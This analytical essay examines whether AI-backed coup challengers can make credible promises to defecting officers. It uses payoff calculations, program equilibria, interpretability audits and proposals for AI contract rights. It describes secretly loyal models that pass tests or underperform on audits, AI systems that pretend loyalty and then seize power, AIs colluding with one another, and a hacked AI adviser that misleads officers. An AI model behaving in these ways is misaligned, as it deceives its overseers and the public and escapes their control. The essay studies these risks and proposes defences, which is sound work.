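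The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Leaders could then staff an army or a ministry with systems that obey them alone. The head of an AI company could secretly build systems to serve him, which would pass the army's tests and show no sign of this until he gave an order. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to break into other people's military robots or build their own.

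A challenger does not need to control a whole army. Human plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson said that a tenth of an automated force might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Davidson also described how people could restrain a military government after it had taken power. In Ghana, one such government handed power back to more democratic rulers because dissatisfaction was widespread and the country could not function without the people who were refusing to cooperate. With powerful enough AI, the soldiers might have replaced those people. Forethought applies the same reasoning to a coup leader's own side. He might begin with human supporters and then replace them all, including his closest allies.

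Dean Ball, who works on these questions at OpenAI, points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have paid their soldiers with taxes, which people had to be willing to pay. AI could change this too, because a state that lived on the output of data centres would need much less of that willingness.

Forethought's April 2025 report described these abilities as far beyond those of existing AI, but writers in 2026 have treated them as closer. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) warned that AI models acting without a human leader might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. A human challenger would want many of the same abilities.

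AI's hacking ability has advanced the most visibly. In 2026, Anthropic judged its first Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, too dangerous to release publicly. A small group with such a model needs fewer accomplices to disrupt a government at a critical moment. But no model has yet replaced an army, and disrupting a government's computers is much easier than governing in its place.

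### The officer's calculation

In the earlier worked example of an officer's decision, *p* is his estimate of the chance that the challenger wins, and *k* is his estimate of the chance that it then keeps its word. Suppose a general with several brigades asks for his help. The officer puts *p* at 0.7, and he puts *k* at 0.8 because the general will need officers to run the army afterwards. When *k* is 0.8, he needs *p* to be above 0.65, so he accepts.

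Now suppose that the general makes the same promise but also has an automated force. His chance of winning rises to 0.9, but he will have little use for officers once he has won, so *k* falls to 0.1. The officer now needs *p* to be above 0.91, and he refuses even though the general is more likely to win.

The refusal is a narrow one, however. The table shows how far the officer's trust could fall before he turned the offer down.

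| Challenger's chance of winning | Lowest chance of keeping its word that he would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.96 | 0 |

If AI raised *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 and *k* fell only to 0.2, he would still change sides. So the argument does not show that AI-backed challengers will fail to recruit anyone. Whether they do depends on how fast trust falls as power grows, which nobody has measured, and on the payoffs, which are invented here.

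Whether the officer switches or stays, his expected payoff is lower when the general has robots instead of brigades. With brigades, he expects −11 if he switches and −30 if he stays. With robots, he expects about −52 if he switches and about −50 if he stays.

Above 0.96, he switches even if he is certain the challenger will cheat him, because a defeated loyalist fares slightly worse, at −60. He is surrendering to a threat, so the challenger needs no credible promise of reward to make him switch.

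Even a threat, though, includes a promise that people who give in will do better than people who don't. If a winner who needed nobody left both groups with the same payoff of −60, an officer who expected this would gain nothing by giving in, however likely the challenger was to win. AI surveillance might show the winner exactly who had helped, but the winner would still need a reason to treat them differently.

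Automation can also make standing aside less attractive. In the earlier example, an officer did better by keeping his men in barracks than by active loyalty once *p* passed 0.43, because a new government would need an army. If he expects the winner to replace his unit with machines, giving him a payoff of −50 instead of 20, *p* must exceed 0.86. This could matter a good deal to a challenger who controls only a tenth of the forces and is relying on the rest to stay in barracks.

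These calculations leave out a further loss. A conventional challenger needs many people's trust to win, so doubt about *k* lowers *p*, which gives him a reason to make himself trustworthy before he starts. This is why Myerson's leader gives his captains a court. A challenger who could win with machines would not need officers to believe him, so he would have no reason to bind himself to his promises.

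### Whom would the winner still need?

Forethought accepts that full automation will take time. Until then, the new ruler needs some of the people who helped him, so an officer could reasonably expect to be paid. Suppose the reward of 100 is paid as a salary of 10 a year for ten years, but the winner has machines ready after three years and then retires the officer unharmed. The officer receives 30. Even if he were sure of those three years, defecting would be worthwhile only if the challenger's chance of winning were above 0.73, compared with 0.60 if he fully trusted the promise.

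People disagree about how long the interval would last. Forethought expects that AI from a single project could eventually do more thinking about military technology in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Producing factories, fuel and spare parts would presumably take longer than producing designs.

Others doubt that rulers can escape dependence on their subordinates at all. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that AI moves a ruler's dependence from many people to a few. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing it properly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who eventually sold the throne they protected. The engineers could make a deal with a rival, then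 delay an alert by a few hours.

Russia's government has behaved as if it agreed. Computer specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Kremlin could not know which specialists it would later need, so it tried to keep them all by deferring their conscription, subsidising their mortgages and exempting their firms from taxes.

An engineer who keeps a system running therefore has more leverage over an AI-backed winner than a colonel does. This isn't true of everyone with technical access. Someone who lets the challenger into a network once has nothing left to offer afterward, which is roughly the position Bitner Villegas would have been in after delivering Maduro.

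The engineer's advantage may also be temporary. Gunitsky limits the argument to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon run themselves. Forethought expects AI to take over AI research, which could leave only a project's senior leaders with access to the best models. Christiano thinks this automation will bring much faster progress within a year or two. If so, the engineers would be building the systems that replace them, and a defector among them would be wise to collect any promised reward before that happens.

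Many governments do not have such engineers of their own. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, but Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's flagship data centre. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A challenger who rented his AI might lose it in the same way, perhaps in the middle of a coup. His officers would then have to revise *p* downwards quickly. But he would also need them again, so if he survived, he might be more likely to keep his promises to them.

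Watching people is also easier to automate than forcing them to obey. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that authoritarian rulers still depend on coercion by people who can shirk, defect or disobey. As long as they do, a challenger who wins power and then breaks his promises to his police chief takes a real risk. Rulers will stop needing people at different times in different jobs, and a censor or tax clerk may become dispensable long before a riot policeman does.

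A human challenger might also lose control of his own AI systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because an AI agent can only simulate loyalty and might itself undermine the regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a loyal automated army to strengthen a dictator's hold on power, but adds that others might take over such an army, for instance by hacking it or using instructions that insiders had planted in it. Forethought considers a coup leader whose AI systems only pretend to serve him and later seize power for themselves. That leader could then no longer keep his promise to an officer, even if the officer had correctly judged him to be honest.

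Incumbents are automating too, which can weaken an officer's reasons for staying loyal. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. If an officer expects his own government to dismiss him, the value of staying loyal to an incumbent who survives might fall from 40 to 0. That lowers the threshold for accepting the second offer from 0.91 to 0.89, so the officer who narrowly refused the general with robots now narrowly accepts.

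A general could learn little about his own prospects from official assurances that commanders are irreplaceable. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* counted 45 articles in the Chinese army's newspaper in 2018 that gave human commanders the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with much operational experience. The essay attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi Jinping's distrust of his commanders. Keyword counts cannot establish his motives, and AI has not taken over either man's job.

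### A name, a record and a great deal of money

The challenger's identity helps an officer most when the challenger can reward him immediately. A president can promote a colonel and give the colonel's brother-in-law a contract within days, and the colonel can verify both. A company can hire an official at a large salary. These rewards don't depend on what the challenger will want after victory, but they don't guarantee the officer's later safety.

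A company's long record of never missing a payday is weaker evidence, because it needed that record to recruit again the following year. Officers also have little reason to rely on the law, because no court will enforce an agreement to overthrow the government it serves.

In the earlier example about reputation, a challenger who owed an officer $1 million gained by cheating him if the challenger's chance of needing another defector was below one in four. Forethought thinks that an AI-enabled ruler might stay in power indefinitely. If that ruler never expected to need another defector, a reputation among officers for keeping promises would be worth nothing to him.

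On the other hand, paying them might take only a tiny share of his income. Forethought suggests that systems of this kind could bring in trillions of dollars. If he had promised $10 million to each of 1,000 defectors, he would owe $10 billion, or 1% of a trillion-dollar annual income. A slight preference for keeping his word, or a wish to avoid complaints during the first months, could be enough to make him pay.

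Wealth makes only some promises easier to keep. A general who has been promised command of the army, or a say in the new government, wants power, and profitable data centres don't give the winner more power to share. It is less clear whether wealth makes a promise of safety more believable. Guarding a defector would cost little, but so would getting rid of one who knew embarrassing things about how the coup had succeeded.

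Suppose instead that the winner shared his wealth so widely that both cheated defectors and defeated loyalists ended up at 50, while rewarded defectors still got 100. An officer would have much less to fear from a broken promise, but also much less reason to accept the offer. With *k* at 0.5, he would accept only if the challenger's chance of winning were above 0.91, up from 0.74 in the original example.

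An AI-backed challenger might not make most officers any offer. If he controlled the army's machines through a secret loyalty or a hack, he could approach only a handful of people with access to critical systems, or nobody. The commitment problem would then shrink because he would have few people, if any, to make promises to.

The answer depends partly on the kind of challenger. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leaders of an AI company come to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

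These figures are largely guesswork, as nonplus says. If they are roughly right, an official is more likely to get the decisive request from the head of his own government than from a company chief. The request may also come as an ordinary instruction, with nobody telling him that he is being asked to change sides and no occasion to bargain over what he gets for it.

### An advantage nobody can inspect

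The calculation so far assumes the officer knows that the challenger's AI makes victory more likely. In practice, he may be unable to tell. Forethought points out that the leaders of an AI project might hide how capable their systems are. When the report appeared, no rule required companies to publish what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on outside tests.

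An officer can treat a company's public models as a rough minimum for what it has in private, because companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. He can also get some idea of how many copies it could run from its chips and electricity use. But he can't infer from any of this whether the challenger can disable the particular air defence network that would otherwise shoot down its drones, which is closer to what he needs to know.

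A challenger without such a weapon could also claim to have one, so a challenger that has one must demonstrate it to be believed. The demonstration may make the weapon useless, because engineers who have seen how someone entered a network can close the gap. This is worse for the challenger if the army's systems share software, as Forethought expects they might, because a single repair could then protect most of them.

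Suppose an officer trusts a challenger fairly well, with *k* at 0.8, so he needs *p* to be above 0.65 to accept its offer. The challenger claims to have a secret means of attack. If the claim is true and the secret holds, the challenger has a 90% chance of winning. If the claim is a bluff, it has a 20% chance. The officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is true, which makes *p* 0.41, so he refuses. The challenger then proves its claim, but the incumbent also sees the proof and fixes most of the weakness. This lowers the challenger's chance of winning to 50%, and the officer refuses again. He would have accepted if he had known the claim was true while the method was still secret, because *p* would have been 0.90.

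Anthropic followed this pattern, for peaceful reasons, with the first Mythos model. It gave companies such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase access to the model so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. This showed outsiders that the ability was real, and each repair made that ability less useful for an attack.

A private demonstration carries the same danger, because the challenger cannot tell whether the officer is tempted to defect or will report what he sees. The challenger could instead demonstrate the AI's skill at something harmless, such as difficult mathematics. That would be good evidence that the AI reasons well, but weaker evidence that it can defeat an army.

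Some advantages last even after they are discovered. For example, a government that learned of 100,000 armed robots could not eliminate them with a software fix. But an advantage of that size is hard to hide while it is growing, and nonplus thinks that companies would mostly fail at this stage because the government would notice and step in. A head of government has less to fear from discovery, because he can build the force openly, call it national defence and let every officer see how large it is.

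A challenger can also try to raise *p* by deception. Forethought imagines an army whose officers mostly use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Plotters hack it so that it tells all of its users at the same moment that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. This is like seizing a radio station, except that each officer hears the news from an adviser he has consulted for months. If the deception works, the plotters don't have to promise anyone anything. To check the claim, an officer would need a second adviser from another company and time to ask it.

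## What guarantees would an AI or an AI-backed challenger need?

If an officer cannot tell whether a challenger's AI works as advertised, the AI does not help him judge whether the challenger will keep its promises. He might still accept an offer if he had some guarantee beyond the challenger's good character. He could be allowed to inspect the AI system, a court could enforce the AI's promises, another AI system might enforce the bargain, or a state might back it.

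### Programs that read each other

An officer cannot read a human leader's mind to check what the leader will do after victory, but anyone who has a computer program's code can read it before relying on the program. Game theorists have worked out what this makes possible.

In Farrell and Rabin's example, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. A partner who slacks alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. Suppose each partner hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. Both partners submit the same program, which works hard if the other program is identical to it and otherwise slacks. Both programs work hard, and each partner gets 7. If one partner instead submits a program that always slacks, the other program detects the difference and slacks too, so the partner who switched gets 6. Neither partner gains by changing programs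 alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

This arrangement breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that cooperation would collapse if one partner added a comment to the code, because the two programs would no longer be identical, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

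*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit such a program. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two of them cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of cooperation would bring about cooperation, then a proof of cooperation exists.

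Real AI systems rarely see each other's full workings. One may only be able to question another, or know that both belong to the same family of models. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs with partial information about each other, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see a danger in this, because AI systems meant to check one another might collude. The result also suggests that an AI challenger might reach an understanding more easily with the incumbent's AI systems than with the incumbent's colonels.

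A challenger cannot read an officer as he can read its program, but it doesn't need to if he acts first. He only has to read the program that will pay him after he changes sides, and be sure that it will run and will control the money. That would raise *k*, his trust in the promise, but give him no information about who will win. He would also need to read the program carefully, because it could be written to mislead him. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and some of the resulting strategies were deceptive.

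### Reading a neural network

An automatic payment contract is close to a program that an officer could read, but a large language model is not. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, and even someone who has the whole file cannot yet predict what the model will do after a coup.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. They have had some success, in one case using a model's internal activity to detect a hidden behaviour that standard tests had missed. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that many behaviours remain unexplained. The most detailed methods need too much computing power for the largest models, while methods that need less give a coarse picture and may fail on unfamiliar inputs, which would include victory over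 a government.

Researchers also often study a simpler stand-in that reproduces the model's internal activity in a more readable form. Even if they find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, the model may still have one, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Barez and colleagues add that capable models might learn to hide information from inspection methods they know about.

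*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often inspection succeeds. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. Using ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that analysed the models' internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the results worse. The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better.

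Suppose an officer thinks an AI system is equally likely to be reliable or to be planning to cheat him. An audit that catches 58% of cheats and never flags a reliable system finds nothing wrong. His confidence that the system is reliable should rise from 50% to 70%. In the worked example of an officer's decision, he would then change sides if the challenger's chance of winning were above about 0.67, instead of 0.74. In practice, the audit should probably raise his confidence by less, because investigators can provoke many hidden behaviours in conversation but cannot test how a system responds to a real victory.

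The officer could hardly carry out the audit himself, so the challenger would have to give its weights to an inspector he trusted. The inspector could then copy them or search them for weaknesses, an enormous risk for an AI system hiding from its developer or from the government it meant to overthrow.

### Proof of which model is running

Proving which model produced a message is easier than proving what the model will do. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how software in such an area can compute a fingerprint of a model's weights and sign it, so an outsider can confirm which model gave an answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that this evidence is only as good as the manufacturer's system for vouching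 for its chips. AI companies offer little such proof so far. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out sealed machines but does not provide this proof for answers from its Gemini models, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no comparable service.

A colonel could use a fingerprint to check that an offer came from the same system that had kept its word to other people. But the fingerprint only identifies a computation that has already happened, and the operator can load different weights the next morning. If the colonel checks again, he will discover the change, but he may already have defected.

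Developers replace models for ordinary reasons too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that Anthropic published a revised constitution for Claude in January 2026. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. An officer who had verified an earlier Claude would have learned little about how a model trained on the new text would treat him. To rely on the system's future behavior, he would need someone who could stop the operator from changing the system or punish the operator for doing so.

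### Contracts and courts

Courts enforce deals made with companies but not deals made with AI systems. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that under present law, anyone who makes a deal with an AI system can refuse to carry it out. The system's owner can also forbid the deal, seize the proceeds or delete the system.

To prevent a war between people and AI, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting AI systems with roughly human abilities make contracts, hold property and sue those who injure them. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so both attack. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce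 small trades one by one, and if each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

This result requires both sides to expect a long series of trades, but an officer's defection is usually a single trade. The model leaves out the possibility that trading will stop. If each trade had more than about a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total would never reach 5,000.

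Salib and Goldstein reject a simpler idea, giving AI systems a right not to be deleted, for a reason that also applies to defectors. Honouring that right would burden humans without benefiting them, so AI systems would expect humans to abandon it when the burden grew. Trade keeps making both sides richer, so both have a reason to continue. Repaying a defector who has nothing left to offer would likewise burden the winner without any benefit in return.

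One serious objection to the proposal is that powerful AI systems might obey the law only when it suits them, as realist scholars of international relations say powerful states do with international law. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, police and judges already act within a legal order, and that no judge is likely to enforce an AI system's contract unless the law says so. This is convincing as long as the legal order lasts, but a coup is an attempt to replace the people who run it.

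The other objection is that owning property would make AI systems more dangerous, because they could buy weapons or influence. They could also pay officials in advance, which would remove one of the officer's doubts. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderately powerful AI system with no rights would have reason to attack anyway, while trade would give it a reason to wait. The law could also withdraw its rights if it used its wealth to become more threatening. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to privacy, which might make secret offers to officials easier to detect. But they accept that a system would have no reason to keep trading if it could win with almost no losses or had no use for human work, and many challengers would like to be in that position.

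Even if AI systems had all these rights, no court would enforce an offer to an officer. Courts do not enforce agreements to commit crimes, and anyone who sued over this one would be confessing to it. The officer will be on trial if the challenger loses, and if it wins, he will have to sue the new government before judges it can replace. Salib and Goldstein make the general point that parties "cannot credibly commit to not capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts". The winner would not control a foreign court, but that court would have little reason to uphold a plot against another state and could not get the officer out of prison.

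### An AI system as enforcer

An AI system might be able to hold a winner to its word when no court can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It argues that people could then build institutions that would faithfully pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. Groups with different values could solve commitment problems by designing AI systems that embody a compromise between them and giving those systems the military power to enforce it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement, in which an AGI has a constitution, the goal of upholding it and the power to do so.

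Such an enforcer would have clear advantages for a defector over a human guarantor. It need not die or retire, and its designers could try to keep it from losing interest the way Russia did in southern Syria.

Keeping an accurate record of the bargain would be the easiest part. If each stored copy has a 1% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, a system that keeps three copies and follows the majority has only about a 0.03% chance of getting it wrong. The system could also preserve an AI that had discussed the terms with everyone involved, and consult it about cases nobody had foreseen. This would make it harder for a winner to claim that an officer had acted too late to earn his reward.

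Keeping the system committed to the bargain would be harder, because AI systems that learn about the world may change what they value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting systems to a state that has passed extensive tests. Several copies could judge important questions separately, and copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. They are less certain about this step than about memory, but think it is more likely than not to succeed. They also stress that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving an AI system the intended goals in the first place.

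Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. The paper assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. That assumption does not hold when an officer is deciding whether to defect, because a challenger that still needs his help does not have such dominance and cannot give it to an enforcer. He has to trust the challenger to switch the enforcer on after victory and make it stronger than the challenger itself. The winner would gain by breaking that promise too. If the winner kept it, the enforcer would become the real ruler, and the officer would depend on how it behaved.

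Somebody would also have to check that the builders had given the system the goal they described. In the arrangement that Finnveden and colleagues imagine, the institution tests its own systems, so an officer would have to trust the results it reported. Outside testing may not be enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside testers mostly failed to detect a model's planted loyalty to one politician, while a check of its training data revealed it. The officer would therefore need an inspector who could examine how the system was built, and he is unlikely to find one during a secret plot.

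Anyone who controls the system's chips, its updates or the version restored after a reset could alter the system. Keeping three copies and taking a majority vote protects a promise against accidents, but if a builder changes the original, every later copy will contain the change and the vote will confirm it. Resets that protect the system's values could also erase its obligations.

Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, treats this as the old problem of unchecked power. It argues that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power, which requires dividing that power. Several rival parties could each hold a veto over changes to the enforcer. The officer would then rely on those parties to stay independent of the winner, much as Myerson's captains rely on one another at court. Their independence would be at risk if they lived in the country, because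 the winner could arrest them.

A bargain that nobody could alter would also bind people who had no say in it. It could shield a torturer from every later government, however strongly voters and victims objected.

### Borrowing a sponsor's name

An AI challenger might do better to find a state, a company or a well-known person to guarantee its offer. A state can provide what an AI system lacks, including a name the officer recognises, a territory where he can live and guards to protect him. Ukraine paid the pilot Maksym Kuzminov and helped move his family before he flew. A state willing to fight can also raise the challenger's chance of winning, which neither inspection nor a contract can do.

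The promise is then no more reliable than the sponsor's. Suppose an officer thinks that an AI system has a 95% chance of keeping its word and that its sponsor has a 60% chance. If he needs the AI system to pay him and the sponsor to shelter him, he has a 57% chance of getting both, assuming that neither affects the other. Even if the AI system were certain to keep its word, this would rise only to 60%. If either could fulfil the whole promise alone, the chance would be 98%, but an AI system without territory cannot give him somewhere to live.

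A sponsor may break the promise because it wants good relations with the new government, or with the old one if the attempt fails. It can claim it never knew what the AI system had offered in its name. A company that owns the system can cancel the deal, since the law treats the system as its property. The system also cannot rely on an agreement with its owner to share the proceeds, because the owner can break that agreement too.

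An officer should therefore examine the sponsor's incentives and record more closely than the AI system's. A private individual who backs the promise only with his name offers very little assurance, since the incumbent can arrest that sponsor, who may also have no way to make the system pay.

Sponsorship can also put officers off. An officer willing to help his fellow citizens remove a president may refuse to do so for a foreign power.

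### Who can still refuse?

A challenger that wants to reward and protect a defector for years needs help from many people who had no part in the plot. Any of them may refuse, which gives a constitutional government several ways to obstruct the bargain. AI and robotics could replace some of these people more easily than others.

| Who can refuse | What the bargain needs from them | What AI and robotics could change |
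|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | Money the defector can keep and spend | Automatic payment can avoid a bank during the transfer, but he still needs people to accept the money |
| **States** | A legal home, and a refusal to hand him over | Very little, unless the challenger controls territory |
| **Guards** | Protection every day | Robots could do much of the work, though whoever maintains or updates them could still refuse |
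| **Courts and prosecutors** | No trial, and no seizure of his property | A winner could automate its own courts, but not foreign ones |
| **Technicians and power workers** | Electricity and working computers for the AI system | Robots could eventually replace them |

Guards and technicians are probably the easiest to replace, because their work is mainly physical or technical. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AGI could eventually do every job an institution needs to survive, including producing its energy. Salib and Goldstein think an AI system that is short of computer chips might still prefer to hire people to look after its servers. A foreign government's recognition of a pardon or passport is harder to automate, because the document's value comes from that government's willingness to honour it.

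A winner with robot guards could protect a defector without anyone else's consent, but it would gain that ability just as it lost its main reason to protect him.

A government that fears a coup can make such offers less credible by protecting people's ability to refuse to cooperate with plotters. It can announce that its courts will never recognise payments or pardons promised for overthrowing the constitution, and seek agreements with other states to deny plotters refuge. It can also keep people in some of the guard posts and control rooms where a refusal would matter, and make sure that no single person can command the machines or change their software. Officers who know about these measures in advance have less reason to believe that a reward would last.

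Dictators could use many of the same measures. A bank that freezes a coup plotter's account might also freeze the account of an officer who fled after refusing to fire on a crowd, and a border official may be unable to tell the two men apart. Democratic governments would therefore need to protect people who refuse unlawful orders while denying refuge to those who try to overthrow a constitutional government.

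These measures work on officers who want a reward they can keep. They will not stop someone who acts from conviction, who has already received everything he wanted, or who believes he is obeying an ordinary order from his own head of government.
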